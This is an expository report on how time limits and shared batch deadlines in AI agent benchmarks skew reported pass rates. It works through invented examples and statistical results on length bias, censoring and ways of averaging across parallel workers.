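# Time limits in AI agent evaluations: how cutting off long runs distorts pass rates

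## What is a time limit in an agent evaluation, and what does it hide?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it runs a command, reads a file or opens a web page, then uses the result to decide what to do next. Researchers evaluate an agent by giving it a set of tasks with checkable results and reporting the percentage it passes. Tasks can take minutes or hours, and most tests stop any attempt that exceeds a time limit. A stopped attempt usually counts as a failure, though sometimes it is left out of the count. Either way, the published percentage depends on the limit as well as on the agent, because long attempts tend to be attempts at hard tasks and the limit cuts off more of those.

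The statistical problem is older than language models. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by averaging the results of many random draws. *Anytime Monte Carlo* (Murray, Singh and colleagues, 2016) cites work from 1988 onwards on what happens to this average when the simulation ends at a time limit rather than after a set number of draws. An agent's attempt at a task resembles a random draw, since its result and duration vary from one attempt to the next. How much of the theory applies to agents depends on exactly what the time limit stops.

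### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and fixed criteria for success, and a "trial" as one attempt at a task. This report calls a trial a run. Anthropic distinguishes the software that lets a model act (it passes the model's commands to the tools and the results back) from the software that administers the test. One term can cover both when the question is timing, so "harness" here means the software around a model that gives it tools, passes messages and ends the run. An "agent" in a results table is therefore a model together with a harness, and the same model may be faster or slower in another harness.

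The agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can do no damage. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks built with industry experts, uses a remote virtual machine as its sandbox. The machine has four folders, which hold the input files, the software, the agent's output and the reference answers. The agent may write only to the output folder and cannot see the reference answers. When the agent stops, a grader (in this benchmark a short program) compares the output with the references or a rubric and returns a score between 0 and 1.

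Graders of this kind check what the agent did to its environment, regardless of what the agent claims. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's last message says that the flight is booked, and the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

A model's output varies between runs, so a single run per task is a noisy measurement. An agent might pass one task 90% of the time and another only half the time. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, and the pass rate is the share of all runs, across all tasks, that pass.

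In an agent evaluation, the time limit is part of the task. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "a timed exam" made up of an instruction, an environment, a known correct solution, grading code, and an allowance of processor, memory and clock time. The paper is about Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents solve at a command line. The benchmark's maintainers enforce its time limits. In September 2025 the company OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the top score, but it had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving a student extra time in an exam. The maintainers took the score down until the company resubmitted under the proper limits, and the agent then returned to first place.

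### One run, from start to timeout

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Setting Limits*, a chapter of its manual, gives two reasons for setting a limit. An agent can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing. It can also launch a command that takes extremely long or hangs forever, and a hung command would keep the run from ever ending.

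Suppose an agent has 30 minutes to build a statistical model and save its results to a file. The harness starts a fresh sandbox, gives the agent the instruction and starts the timer. The agent reads the data, installs some packages and writes a script. The script fails after twenty minutes. The agent finds the mistake and writes that it will now run the corrected version, but the 30 minutes are up and the harness ends the run. A run stopped by its time limit is called a timeout.

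*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), on a collection of agent benchmarks converted to one format, lists the signs of a timeout in a run's record: the error field records a timeout, the duration is within about 5% of the time limit, and the last message describes an action that never happened. The unfinished work often also contains a bug or a wrong answer, and a reader cannot tell from the record whether the agent would have caught it with more time.

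Evaluations differ in how they grade unfinished work. Inspect grades whatever exists when the limit is reached, and according to its manual the result is nearly always "incorrect". In the Terminal-Bench runs that Buchanan and colleagues analysed, the grader also checked the state the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded passed. An agent could pass this way if it had already written a correct file and was still checking it when time ran out.

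Other evaluators are stricter. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build prediction models from tables of data, and counts a run that exceeds its limit as a timeout even if a submission file exists. The evaluation code documented in Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalTimeoutError* gives every run that times out a reward of zero.

In *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of everyday online tasks, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) excluded any attempt that a timeout or technical failure had interrupted, and reran the task until an attempt finished without interruption.

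That rule groups timeouts with technical failures, but many evaluators separate them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), on how tool-using agents fail, counts a run as a failure if the agent exhausts its own budget, but excludes it from the main analysis if broken infrastructure ended it. The share of runs lost to infrastructure can be large. Buchanan and colleagues set aside roughly 27% of their raw trials as infrastructure errors before breaking down the outcomes of the rest.

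What a 30-minute limit means depends on the clock. Inspect has one clock that measures ordinary time and another that subtracts time spent waiting, for instance for a busy model server or for a person to approve a step. Under an ordinary clock, a run can time out because the provider's servers were slow. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports anecdotally, without measurements, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times do. Inspect can also cap messages, money or tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), and a run that hits one of those caps is hard to interpret for much the same reason as one that times out.

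### A deadline for each run, or one for the whole batch

The time limits discussed so far cap how long a single run may take. Some evaluations have a batch budget, which is one deadline for a whole set of runs.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that agents must work out without instructions, has examples of both. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the official evaluation on the competition site Kaggle gives a submission nine hours on one graphics processor for all the hidden games together. An earlier contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025), allowed eight hours. An entrant may also want a limit on each game. The template in ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle* has a setting for this, with advice to keep it low, because if it is too high, the scorecard is not ready in time and the entire submission fails.

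When each run has its own time limit, the evaluator knows in advance how many runs there will be, and a slow run takes no time from the others. When the whole batch shares a time budget, a slow run leaves less time for later runs. If an agent works through its tasks one after another, nine hours is enough for 108 five-minute runs or nine one-hour runs, so the number of finished runs depends on which tasks came up. Murray and colleagues study this situation for simulations, where the budget makes the number of results random and dependent on the results.

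### Three pass rates from the same runs

An invented example shows how a time limit on each run affects a score. Suppose 80% of the tasks in a benchmark are easy and 20% are hard. A run on an easy task takes 5 minutes and passes 90% of the time. A run on a hard task takes 60 minutes and passes 40% of the time. These durations are run times, meaning how long a run would last if nothing external stopped it.

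If 100 runs in these proportions each continue until they end on their own, 72 of the 80 easy runs and 8 of the 20 hard runs pass. The untimed pass rate, which is the share of runs that would pass without a time limit, is therefore 80%.

With a 30-minute limit, the easy runs finish as before, but all 20 hard runs time out, including the 8 that would have passed. The timeout rate (the share of runs that end in a timeout) is therefore 20%. We can then calculate two pass rates. The timed pass rate is the share of all runs that finish within the limit and pass, so timeouts count as failures. The finished-only pass rate is the share of finished runs that pass.

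| Pass rate | Passes | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed | 72 easy + 8 hard | 100 runs | 80% |
| Timed, 30-minute limit | 72 easy | 100 runs | 72% |
| Finished-only, 30-minute limit | 72 easy | 80 runs | 90% |

The agent and the tasks are the same in all three rows. Any limit between 5 and 60 minutes would produce these figures, and with a limit longer than 60 minutes, all three rates would be 80%.

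All three rates are valid measures. The timed rate is useful to someone who will wait half an hour and no longer, and the finished-only rate to someone who has a finished piece of work and wonders whether to trust it. Readers go wrong when they mistake either one for the untimed rate, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask what an agent can do.

The 30-minute limit hides how the 20 hard runs would have ended. The record would contain the same 72 passes, 8 failures and 20 timeouts whether the agent would have eventually failed all 20 or passed them all, but the untimed pass rate would be 72% in the first case and 92% in the second.

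Statisticians distinguish censoring from truncation. Censoring means knowing only that a run lasted longer than the limit, and not how it would have ended. Truncation means leaving such runs out of the data altogether. In the example, a censored record has 100 lines, 20 of which give a duration of "more than 30 minutes" and no final result. A truncated record has 80 lines, and a reader cannot tell that there were ever 100. The reader can calculate the timed rate, the finished-only rate and the timeout rate from the censored record, but only the finished-only rate of 90% from the truncated one.

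Real scores fit these definitions only approximately. The rules of *TML-Bench* and Thinking Machines produce timed rates. A benchmark that grades the work left by timed-out runs gives a score slightly higher than the timed rate. If 11.8% of the 20 timeouts in the example passed, the score would be about 74% instead of 72%.

Huang and colleagues publish a score close to a finished-only rate, but they retry attempts that run out of time. Retrying keeps every task in the average at full weight, so hard tasks don't drop out of the score as they do in the invented benchmark. It still selects for speed within each task, because only the slow attempts are replaced. In the invented benchmark, the retries would never end, since no hard run can finish in 30 minutes. Huang and colleagues used a longer limit of 50 minutes for each turn of the conversation.

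The untimed rate is hard to measure because the evaluator would have to wait for every run to finish, and some never do. Evaluators can instead set a limit so long that almost no run reaches it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 (2026) does this by allowing eight hours for every task. Its maintainers say that the leading models now rarely or never time out, except Claude Sonnet 5, which still sometimes does. Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits on an earlier version to as much as 32 times their original length, after which few runs timed out except those of the small models.

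Other evaluators turn off the declared limits. Software from the company Prime Intellect can run tasks written for another system, Harbor, but by default it ignores their time limits because the task writers chose them for Harbor's own runtime. Anthropic writes that agents with different time limits "aren't taking the same test", and here the same task files can produce a timed rate on one system and something close to an untimed rate on another.

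A reader who sees 72% or 90% on a leaderboard therefore needs to know which of the three rates it is, and whether the records of the time-limited runs contain enough information to calculate one of the others from it.

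## Why are the runs still going at a deadline unusually long ones?

Suppose one machine works through the invented benchmark one run at a time, in random order, until a batch budget of roughly nine hours runs out. The deadline will usually interrupt a run. That run has a 75% chance of being on a hard task, even though only one run in five is, because hard runs take up three quarters of the machine's time.

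A moment picked at random is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, which probabilists call the inspection paradox. The usual example is a bus stop, and *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) takes it from a textbook by Feller. Buses pass purely at random, ten minutes apart on average, and a passenger arrives at an arbitrary moment. One argument gives an average wait of ten minutes, because the time since the last bus has no bearing on when the next will come. Another gives five minutes, because the passenger should arrive, on average, halfway through a ten-minute gap.

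Ten minutes is correct, although Arratia and colleagues fault the reasoning on both sides. A passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one because long gaps contain more moments. The gaps in which passengers arrive average twenty minutes, so the average wait is half of that, or ten minutes. An early draft of the survey, *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010), uses the example of a dart thrown at a line divided into intervals, where an interval x times as long is x times as likely to be hit.

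### The length-biased distribution

The general formula comes from counting minutes instead of runs. In the invented benchmark, 100 runs take 1,600 minutes.

| Type of run | Share of runs | Minutes per 100 runs | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 5 minutes | 80% | 400 | 25% |
| Hard, 60 minutes | 20% | 1,200 | 75% |

Write X for the run time, E[X] for its mean (here 16 minutes) and f(x) for the share of runs that last x minutes. Runs of length x contribute x · f(x) minutes to that mean, so their share of the machine's time is

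f\*(x) = x · f(x) / E[X]

This is the length-biased distribution, which multiplies the share of runs of each length x by x/E[X]. That factor is 60/16 = 3.75 for hard runs and 5/16 ≈ 0.31 for easy ones.

The mean length of the run in progress is the average of x under f\*, which is E[X²]/E[X]. For the benchmark, this is (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 3,600)/16 = 46.25 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for all runs. It also equals E[X] + Var(X)/E[X], so the two means are equal only if every run takes the same time.

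The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Renewal-Reward Processes and Time-Averages* derives this result by averaging over time. It splits the interval in progress into the time already past and the time to come, each of which averages half the total. The run interrupted at the deadline has therefore been going for about 23 minutes on average and needs about 23 more, which is longer than an average run takes from start to finish.

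Rare, very long runs have a large effect on these figures because the formula squares the run time. Suppose one run in a thousand gets stuck on a hung command and lasts 24 hours. The mean run time rises only from 16 to 17.4 minutes, but the mean length of the run in progress rises from 46 to 161 minutes.

The interrupted run is also less likely to pass. If the evaluator let it finish, it would pass with probability 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5%, compared with 80% for runs in general. The pass rate is lower only because the long runs in this example are on harder tasks. In a benchmark where slow runs passed more often, the interrupted run would be more likely than average to pass.

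Arratia and colleagues prove that a length-biased interval, one picked with probability proportional to its length, is at least as likely as an ordinary one to exceed any given threshold, whatever the distribution of lengths. Huang (2019), in *STAT253/317 Winter 2019 Lecture 18*, states the corresponding inequality for the interval in progress at a given time. In the benchmark, the run in progress has a 75% chance of lasting more than half an hour, compared with 20% for an ordinary run.

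The 75% figure is exact only in the long run. During the first five minutes, the machine is still on its first run, which has a 20% chance of being hard. Just before the one-hour mark, it is on an easy run only if all twelve runs so far were easy. The chance of that is 7%, so the current run has a 93% chance of being hard. This probability then swings around 75% and settles there, and after nine hours the difference is negligible.

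Length bias can also affect quantities other than time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the same formula to gaps in an AI system's knowledge. It places known points along a line and lets users' tasks fall anywhere on it, so tasks land in wide gaps more often than they would if every gap were equally likely.

### The anytime distribution

For a simulation, the value the computer holds when time runs out matters more than the length of the interrupted computation. In *Anytime Monte Carlo*, Murray and colleagues work out the distribution of that value, mainly for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample from directly. In MCMC, the computer produces a sequence of values, called states, each computed from the one before.

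They use three terms:

- The *target distribution*, π, is the distribution the simulation is meant to sample. In the long run the states follow it, provided that each state counts once.
- The *hold time*, H, is the real time the computer needs to get from the current state to the next one. The current state remains the latest available result throughout.
- The *anytime distribution*, α, is the long-run distribution of the state that someone finds on looking at the computer at a given moment.

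Hold times can depend on the state. If a state describes a statistical model with many components, for example, evaluating the model takes longer. The dependence can also be accidental: some programs do a little extra record-keeping whenever they accept a proposed new state, so states from which acceptance is likely hold for longer. The relation between the two distributions is

α(dx) = (E[H | x] / E[H]) · π(dx)

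Here π(dx) is the probability that the target distribution gives to states near x, E[H | x] is the average hold time of state x, and E[H] is the average hold time over all states. The chance of finding the computer at x is proportional to how often x comes up times the average time the computer stays there. If x is the type of task a machine is working on and H is the run time, the formula gives 60/16 × 20% = 75% for hard tasks, as before.

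The preprint's proof tracks the state and its lag, the time since the computer reached it. The long-run joint density of state x and lag l is π(x) multiplied by the probability that x holds for longer than l, divided by E[H]. Adding up over all lags turns that probability into the mean hold time E[H | x], which gives the formula. A corollary shows that the bias comes from states with longer lags. If an observer counts only states with a lag shorter than the shortest possible hold time, those states follow the target distribution exactly.

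The formula uses only the average hold time of each state. If network delays lengthen some computations at random, but equally for every state, the interrupted computation will still tend to be a long one, but the state the observer finds will follow π. The bias arises only if duration is linked to value. Murray and colleagues advise assuming that such a link exists, then checking whether the resulting bias is large enough to matter.

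A longer simulation does not remove this bias, because the final state is always a single state caught at a moment on the clock. Murray and colleagues cite a theorem by Alsmeyer under which the final state's distribution converges to α from almost any starting point. If the first state came from the correct distribution π, extra time makes the final state *more* biased, just as the chance of finding the machine on a hard task rises from 20% to 75%. Averages over all the states do become less biased as the simulation gets longer, in ways the next section examines.

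Some algorithms depend on that final state. In *Anytime Parallel Tempering*, Marie d'Avigneau, Singh and Murray (2020) study a method that runs several chains at once and periodically swaps their current states. If the swaps happen at fixed clock times, states from the length-biased distributions get into the samples. Waiting for every chain to finish its current step avoids the bias, but leaves fast processors idle until the slowest one finishes.

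### Discarding the chain in progress

Murray and colleagues remove the bias by running one more chain than they need. To get K unbiased states from one processor:

1. Set up K + 1 independent chains with the same target distribution.
2. Advance them in rotation, one step of one chain at a time, while the others wait.
3. At the deadline, discard the state of the chain that the processor is working on.
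4. Keep the current states of the K waiting chains.

With two chains, A and B, A's latest state waits while the processor computes B's next step. The wait depends on how long B's step takes, which is unrelated to A's value. The average hold time of a *waiting* state is therefore the same for every value, so the factor E[H | x]/E[H] equals 1 and the waiting state follows π. The chain in progress can still be biased, because its own state affects how long its computation takes. Murray and colleagues prove that with K + 1 chains, in the long run, only the chain in progress is biased and the other K states are independent draws from π.

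The procedure discards a chain based on its place in the rotation, regardless of its value or how long its step has taken. If an evaluator instead discarded whichever step looked slow, that would introduce a new bias.

To test the theory, Murray and colleagues simulated a case where they could calculate the right answer. The target was a gamma distribution, which is skewed and covers positive numbers. Its shape was 2 and its scale ½, giving a mean of 1. Consecutive states were correlated. They also simulated the hold times, which averaged x^p for a state x. The average hold time was constant when p was 0, and grew with the state, its square or its cube when p was 1, 2 or 3. The anytime distribution is then also a gamma distribution, with shape 2 + p and the same scale. The table gives the means calculated from this formula.

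| Average hold time | Target mean | Mean of the chain in progress | Mean if both of 2 chains count | Mean if all 32 chains count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (p = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x (p = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| x² (p = 2) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| x³ (p = 3) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.05 |

The experiment used 2¹⁸ (262,144) chains and 200 units of simulated time. In the first part, every chain ran on its own, starting from the target distribution. At each whole unit of time, Murray and colleagues measured how far the states of all the chains were from the predicted anytime distribution. The distance went to zero for all four values of p, but more slowly for larger p.

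In the second part, they grouped the chains into sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and compared the states with the target. When they kept every chain, a gap remained, though it was smaller in larger sets because only one chain in each set was biased. The gap went to zero when they discarded the chain in progress. This correction loses one state per processor, which is half the output with two chains and about 3% with 32.

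They also tried the method on real hardware, using 128 graphics processors and about four billion simulated particles to estimate one parameter of a weather-like model. The estimate looked much the same as the one from a conventional version without deadlines, and the processors spent less time waiting for each other. This is weaker evidence about bias than the gamma experiment because there was no exact answer to compare against, but it shows that the procedure is practical at scale.

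The original construction requires all the chains to have the same target distribution and the same distribution of hold times. Marie d'Avigneau and colleagues drop that requirement. When the chains in the rotation differ, the probability that the deadline interrupts a given chain is proportional to its average hold time, so slower chains are interrupted more often. Once the interrupted chain is set aside, each of the others still follows its own target distribution.

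### What the correction assumes

The proofs make three assumptions about hold times. One is that every hold time exceeds some minimum, which is true of any real computer. Another is that the average hold time stays below the same fixed bound in every state. A computation that can hang forever breaks this assumption, so the theory applies to agents only if something ends hung commands.

The remaining assumption, which Murray and colleagues call the strongest in their framework, is that hold times follow the same distribution throughout the simulation. A network fault or a competing program can slow the computer temporarily, and their own timing measurements include a band of slow computations that they attribute to another job on a shared server. If the distribution of hold times changes during the simulation, so does the anytime distribution, and discarding one chain may not remove all of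 the bias. Agent evaluations are vulnerable to this problem because model providers' response times may vary over the day.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run. The chains must be able to converge to their target distribution from any starting point, and after a short time the remaining states follow it only approximately.

The correction is meant for a single deadline that interrupts one computation on each processor. If each run has its own time limit, discarding the interrupted runs would remove every run longer than the limit. That is a different problem, covered in a later section.

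### Independent runs

Runs in an agent evaluation are usually simpler than MCMC. Each starts in a fresh sandbox on a new task, so if the tasks are in random order, successive runs are independent draws. Murray and colleagues treat this as a special case in which the last finished draw needs no correction. The hold time H of a finished draw x is the time the computer takes to produce the next draw, and that time does not depend on x. So E[H | x] = E[H], and α equals π.

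At a random moment late in a long batch of the invented benchmark, the run in progress has a 75% chance of being hard, but the last finished run has only a 20% chance. Similarly, the dart is more likely to hit a long interval, but the interval just before it is no more likely than usual to be long, because the lengths of neighbouring intervals are unrelated.

In an agent evaluation, the bias affects the unfinished run, which has no result yet. In MCMC, it affects a finished state, which influences how long it remains the current state because the next computation starts from it.

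The last finished run also tends to be unusually long if neighbouring runs resemble each other. Suppose the evaluator groups tasks of equal difficulty into long blocks. A deadline at a random moment falls in a hard block 75% of the time, and the last finished run is then almost always hard as well. An agent that carries notes from one task to the next could also link neighbouring runs, if what it learned on one task changed how long it spent on the next. Shuffling the tasks breaks up the blocks but doesn't remove a link created by the notes.

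Short batches are a problem even when runs are independent. If the deadline comes after 50 minutes, only easy runs can have finished. In *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint*, Glynn and Heidelberger ask whether to discard the simulations still in progress at the deadline or let them finish. With many machines and a short deadline, the choice can change the average a great deal.

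## Can the finished runs be averaged when one clock stops the whole batch?

Whether an evaluator should discard unfinished runs or let them finish depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the invented benchmark is run on 100 workers, each a machine or a slot on one. Each worker runs the agent on a random task and starts another as soon as that run ends. All the workers start together and stop after a batch budget of 60 minutes. The evaluator wants to estimate the untimed pass rate, which is 80%, and discards the runs still in progress.

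The evaluator can pool the runs by dividing total passes by total finished runs, which Glynn and Heidelberger call perhaps the most obvious thing to do. Or the evaluator can calculate each worker's pass rate and average the 100 rates. The two methods give the same result if every worker finishes the same number of runs, but here the results differ by more than seven percentage points.

### Pooled and per-worker averages

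A hard run takes 60 minutes, so a worker can finish one only if it comes first. On average, 20 of the 100 workers start with a hard task and finish only that. The other 80 finish easy runs until they either draw a hard task, which the deadline interrupts, or have finished twelve. The chance that a worker's first k tasks are all easy is 0.8^k, so the average worker finishes 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹² ≈ 3.73 easy runs.

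| Type of run | Finished by 100 workers | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 372.5 | 335.3 |
| Hard | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 392.5 | 343.3 |

The pooled pass rate is 343.3/392.5, or about 87.5%. Only 5% of the finished runs are hard, compared with 20% of the tasks.

For the per-worker average, the 20 workers that finished a hard run have an expected pass rate of 40%, and the other 80 have an expected pass rate of 90%. The expected average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, which equals the true pass rate. The average from a single batch will vary around this figure.

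The two figures differ because they weight workers differently. In the pooled rate, a worker that finished twelve easy runs counts twelve times as much as one that spent the hour on a hard task, while in the per-worker average they count equally.

### Why the per-worker average is right

Let τ be the run time (the previous section called it X), and let X now be the result of a run, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. N(t) is the number of runs a worker finishes by time t, meaning the largest n for which τ₁ + … + τₙ ≤ t. The following identity then holds:

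E[mean of finished runs; N(t) ≥ 1] = E[X; τ ≤ t]

Each side counts a case as zero when the condition after its semicolon fails. This happens on the left when a worker finishes no runs, and on the right when a run takes longer than t.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose a worker finishes exactly n runs, where n is at least 1. This means that the first n runs fit into t and that the next one does not.
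2. Changing the order of the first n runs affects neither condition. Each of them is therefore equally likely to have come first, and their mean result has the same expectation as the result of the first run: E[mean; N(t) = n] = E[X₁; N(t) = n].
3. Adding this up over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives E[mean; N(t) ≥ 1] = E[X₁; N(t) ≥ 1].
4. A worker finishes at least one run exactly when its first run takes no longer than t. The right-hand side is therefore E[X₁; τ₁ ≤ t].

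Step 2 uses exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs on randomly chosen tasks have this property. The proof doesn't depend on how a run's result relates to its duration, so the identity holds even if every long run fails or every long run passes.

The runs aren't exchangeable if conditions change during the batch. If the model provider's servers slow down after half an hour, the same run would take longer in tenth place than in first, and reordering the runs could change how many finish before the time limit.

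The identity was known before it was used in simulation. Glynn and Heidelberger (1990) start from it as a known result in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations*, and in their 1991 paper they trace it to work by Pathak and Kremers on survey sampling.

For pass/fail results, the right-hand side is the share of runs that finish within t and pass, which is the timed pass rate with a limit of t on each run. So averaging per worker under a batch budget of t gives the same expected score as limiting each run to t. If the evaluator leaves out workers that finished nothing, the expected score is instead the finished-only pass rate for that limit. With a 50-minute budget, the invented benchmark gives 72% if these workers count as zero and 90% if they are left out. With a budget of 60 minutes or more, every worker finishes at least one run, so both versions give 80%.

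### How fast the bias falls

Subtracting the untimed pass rate from both sides of the identity gives a bias of −E[X; τ > t]. The score loses only the passes of runs that would have taken longer than the *whole* budget.

The bias is usually small. If one run in a thousand lasts 24 hours and the batch budget is nine hours, the bias is at most 0.1 percentage points. A run that hangs forever and would count as a failure anyway adds no bias, provided that workers with no finished runs score zero.

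Glynn and Heidelberger give general rates, which depend on how common very long runs are:

- If every run takes less than some fixed time B, the bias is exactly zero once the budget exceeds B.
- If E[|X|e^(θτ)] is finite for some positive θ, which requires very long runs to be exponentially rare, the bias falls faster than e^(−θt).
- If only E[|X|τ^k] is finite for some positive k, the bias falls faster than 1/t^k.

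Many evaluations meet the first condition because they also limit each run. If every run stops after 30 minutes and the batch lasts nine hours, no run can outlast the batch. The batch deadline then adds no bias to the per-worker average. However, that average estimates the timed rate for a 30-minute limit, not the untimed rate.

When some runs may outlast the budget, the remaining bias can be removed by letting any worker that has finished nothing by the deadline complete its first run. Every other worker stops as before. This adds back the missing term E[X; τ > t]. With a 50-minute budget, the 20 workers still on a hard first task continue for another ten minutes, which raises the expected score by 0.2 × 40% = 8 percentage points, from 72% to 80%.

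*Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017) uses this version to combine simulation results from many processors. For a fixed budget and a large number of processors, it also gives a confidence interval that treats each processor's average as one observation. An evaluator can compute a standard error in the same way, by dividing the standard deviation of the worker averages by the square root of the number of workers.

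Equal weights make the estimate less precise. For the 100 workers and the 60-minute budget, the standard error of the per-worker average is about 3.4 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 137 runs, although the workers finish nearly 400.

### Many workers and a short budget

Adding workers reduces the random error in a score but leaves the bias unchanged. With 100 workers, the usual 95% confidence interval around the pooled rate would run from about 84% to 91%, which excludes the true value of 80%. With 10,000 workers, it would narrow to between 87.1% and 87.8%.

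Philip Heidelberger, a researcher at IBM, proved in 1988 that this happens in general. According to Glynn and Heidelberger, he showed that some of the most obvious estimates from parallel simulations converge to the wrong value, with probability one, as the number of processors grows. His earlier conference paper, *Statistical Analysis of Parallel Simulations*, found that for estimates that do converge to the right value, the expected time to finish grows without limit as processors are added, unless the time for a single simulation is bounded.

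If parallel simulations have random run times, an unbiased estimate requires waiting for unfinished runs while other processors sit idle. Wagner (1989) made this point in *Re: Distributed simulation*, replying to a newsgroup participant who had proposed replacing a simulation of length T with P simulations of length T/P, one on each processor. The participant argued that this would keep every processor fully busy, a claim Wagner called "statistically untrue". Because of the waiting, the speedup from P processors approaches P/log P instead of P under certain assumptions.

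The per-worker average can have the same problem if some runs outlast the budget, but a much smaller budget is enough to fix it. For a confidence interval to be valid, the bias must be small compared with the standard error, which shrinks as the number of workers grows. Under Glynn and Heidelberger's basic assumptions, the interval is valid in the limit if the number of workers grows no faster than the cube of the budget, so doubling the time allows eight times as many workers. They caution that the constants in such results are unknown in practice, so an evaluator can't use the cube rule to decide whether 100 workers are too many for one hour.

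### Finishing the runs in progress

The pooled rate is correct if every worker finishes the run it is on at the deadline. The explanation is Wald's equation, which concerns the total of a random number of results. If M is the number of runs that count, then

E[X₁ + … + X_M] = E[M] · E[X]

provided that M is a stopping time. This means that the decision to stop after n runs depends only on those n runs, and not on later ones.

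Huang's *STAT253/317 Lecture 15* shows that N(t), the number of runs finished by the deadline, is not a stopping time. Knowing that the fourth run is the last to finish before the deadline requires knowing that the fifth will overrun. N(t) + 1, the number of the first run to end after the deadline, is a stopping time because identifying that run requires no information about later ones.

Huang proves the equation by considering one run at a time. Run j counts if time remains after the earlier runs. This is determined before run j starts, so it is independent of run j's result. Each run that counts therefore contributes the ordinary pass rate on average, and summing over j gives the equation. If the evaluator discards unfinished runs, whether run j counts also depends on its own duration, and the proof fails.

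In the example, finishing the runs in progress adds one run per worker. About 73 of the 100 extra runs are hard runs that the deadline would have interrupted. The other 27 come from workers whose last run ended exactly on the hour and who start another under the N(t) + 1 definition. The extra runs add about 50.7 passes, so the pooled rate becomes (343.3 + 50.7)/(392.5 + 100) = 394/492.5, or 80%.

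Wald's equation also gives the size of the error when the evaluator discards these runs. With many workers, the pooled rate differs from the untimed rate by

(untimed pass rate − pass rate of the run in progress) / E[N(t)]

For the one-hour budget, the error is (80 − 50.7)/3.93 ≈ 7.5 points. In a long batch, the run in progress when the clock stops would pass 52.5% of the time because of the length bias. After nine hours, each worker has finished about 34 runs, so the error is (80 − 52.5)/34, or about 0.8 points. If slow runs passed more often than fast ones, the error would have the opposite sign and the pooled rate would be too low.

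It might seem that finishing the runs in progress would also improve the per-worker average, but it makes it worse:

| Averaging method | Discard runs in progress | Finish runs in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all runs | 87.5% | 80% |
| Average per worker | 80% | 74% |

The 74% is too low because every worker's average now includes the run in progress at the deadline, which is usually hard. A worker that gets a hard task early has few other runs to balance it. According to Glynn and Heidelberger's 1990 paper, the bias from including the last run is of order 1/t, while the bias from discarding it falls faster than 1/t.

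With a single worker, the two averaging methods give the same result, and the evaluator should discard the run in progress, provided that the budget is longer than any run. With many workers, the evaluator can either finish the runs in progress and pool all the results, or discard those runs and average the workers' pass rates. With 100 workers, finishing and pooling gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, roughly half that of the per-worker average, but the batch may take up to an hour longer.

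The batch ends only when its slowest worker does, so without an upper bound on run times, the wait gets longer as workers are added, and one hung command can hold up the whole batch. Heidelberger found that the total time grows like the logarithm of the number of processors for a variety of run-time distributions. In those cases, going from 100 workers to 1,000 adds about as much waiting as going from 10 to 100.

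### Scores from a batch that is still running

An evaluator who checks the score halfway through a batch sets a deadline without meaning to. The finished runs at that moment are the ones a batch budget of the same length would have left. For the invented benchmark and a large number of workers, the expected scores are:

| Time since the start | Pooled rate | Per-worker average, empty workers left out |
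|---|---|---|
| 5 to 55 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 87.5% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 83.9% | 80% |
| 9 hours | 80.8% | 80% |

The pooled rate falls by nine points over the day only because the mix of finished tasks changes. Someone watching it might wrongly suspect that the agent or the model server was getting worse.

Interim scores are also a poor way to compare agents. Suppose a second agent has the same chance of passing each task but works twice as fast. After one hour, it has got as far as the first agent gets in two hours, so its pooled rate is 83.9%, compared with 87.5% for the slower agent. The slower agent appears better, although their untimed pass rates are identical.

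The same problem arises in simulation studies that compare many designs, such as possible layouts for a factory, and drop the weak ones along the way. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Fully Sequential Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking-and-Selection Problems in Parallel Computing Environments*, compare it to a queue with several servers, where a customer with a quick request can leave before one who arrived earlier. Parallel simulations likewise finish in a different order from the one in which they started. If duration is related to performance, the early results are not a random sample.

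Their remedy is to list results in the order the runs started and compare designs only when every result up to a given position is in. Ni, Henderson and colleagues (2015) use the same principle in *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*. Their program numbers each batch of simulations before it starts and assembles the batches in that order, whatever order they finish in. They collect a fixed number of results, however long that takes, rather than however many finish in a fixed time.

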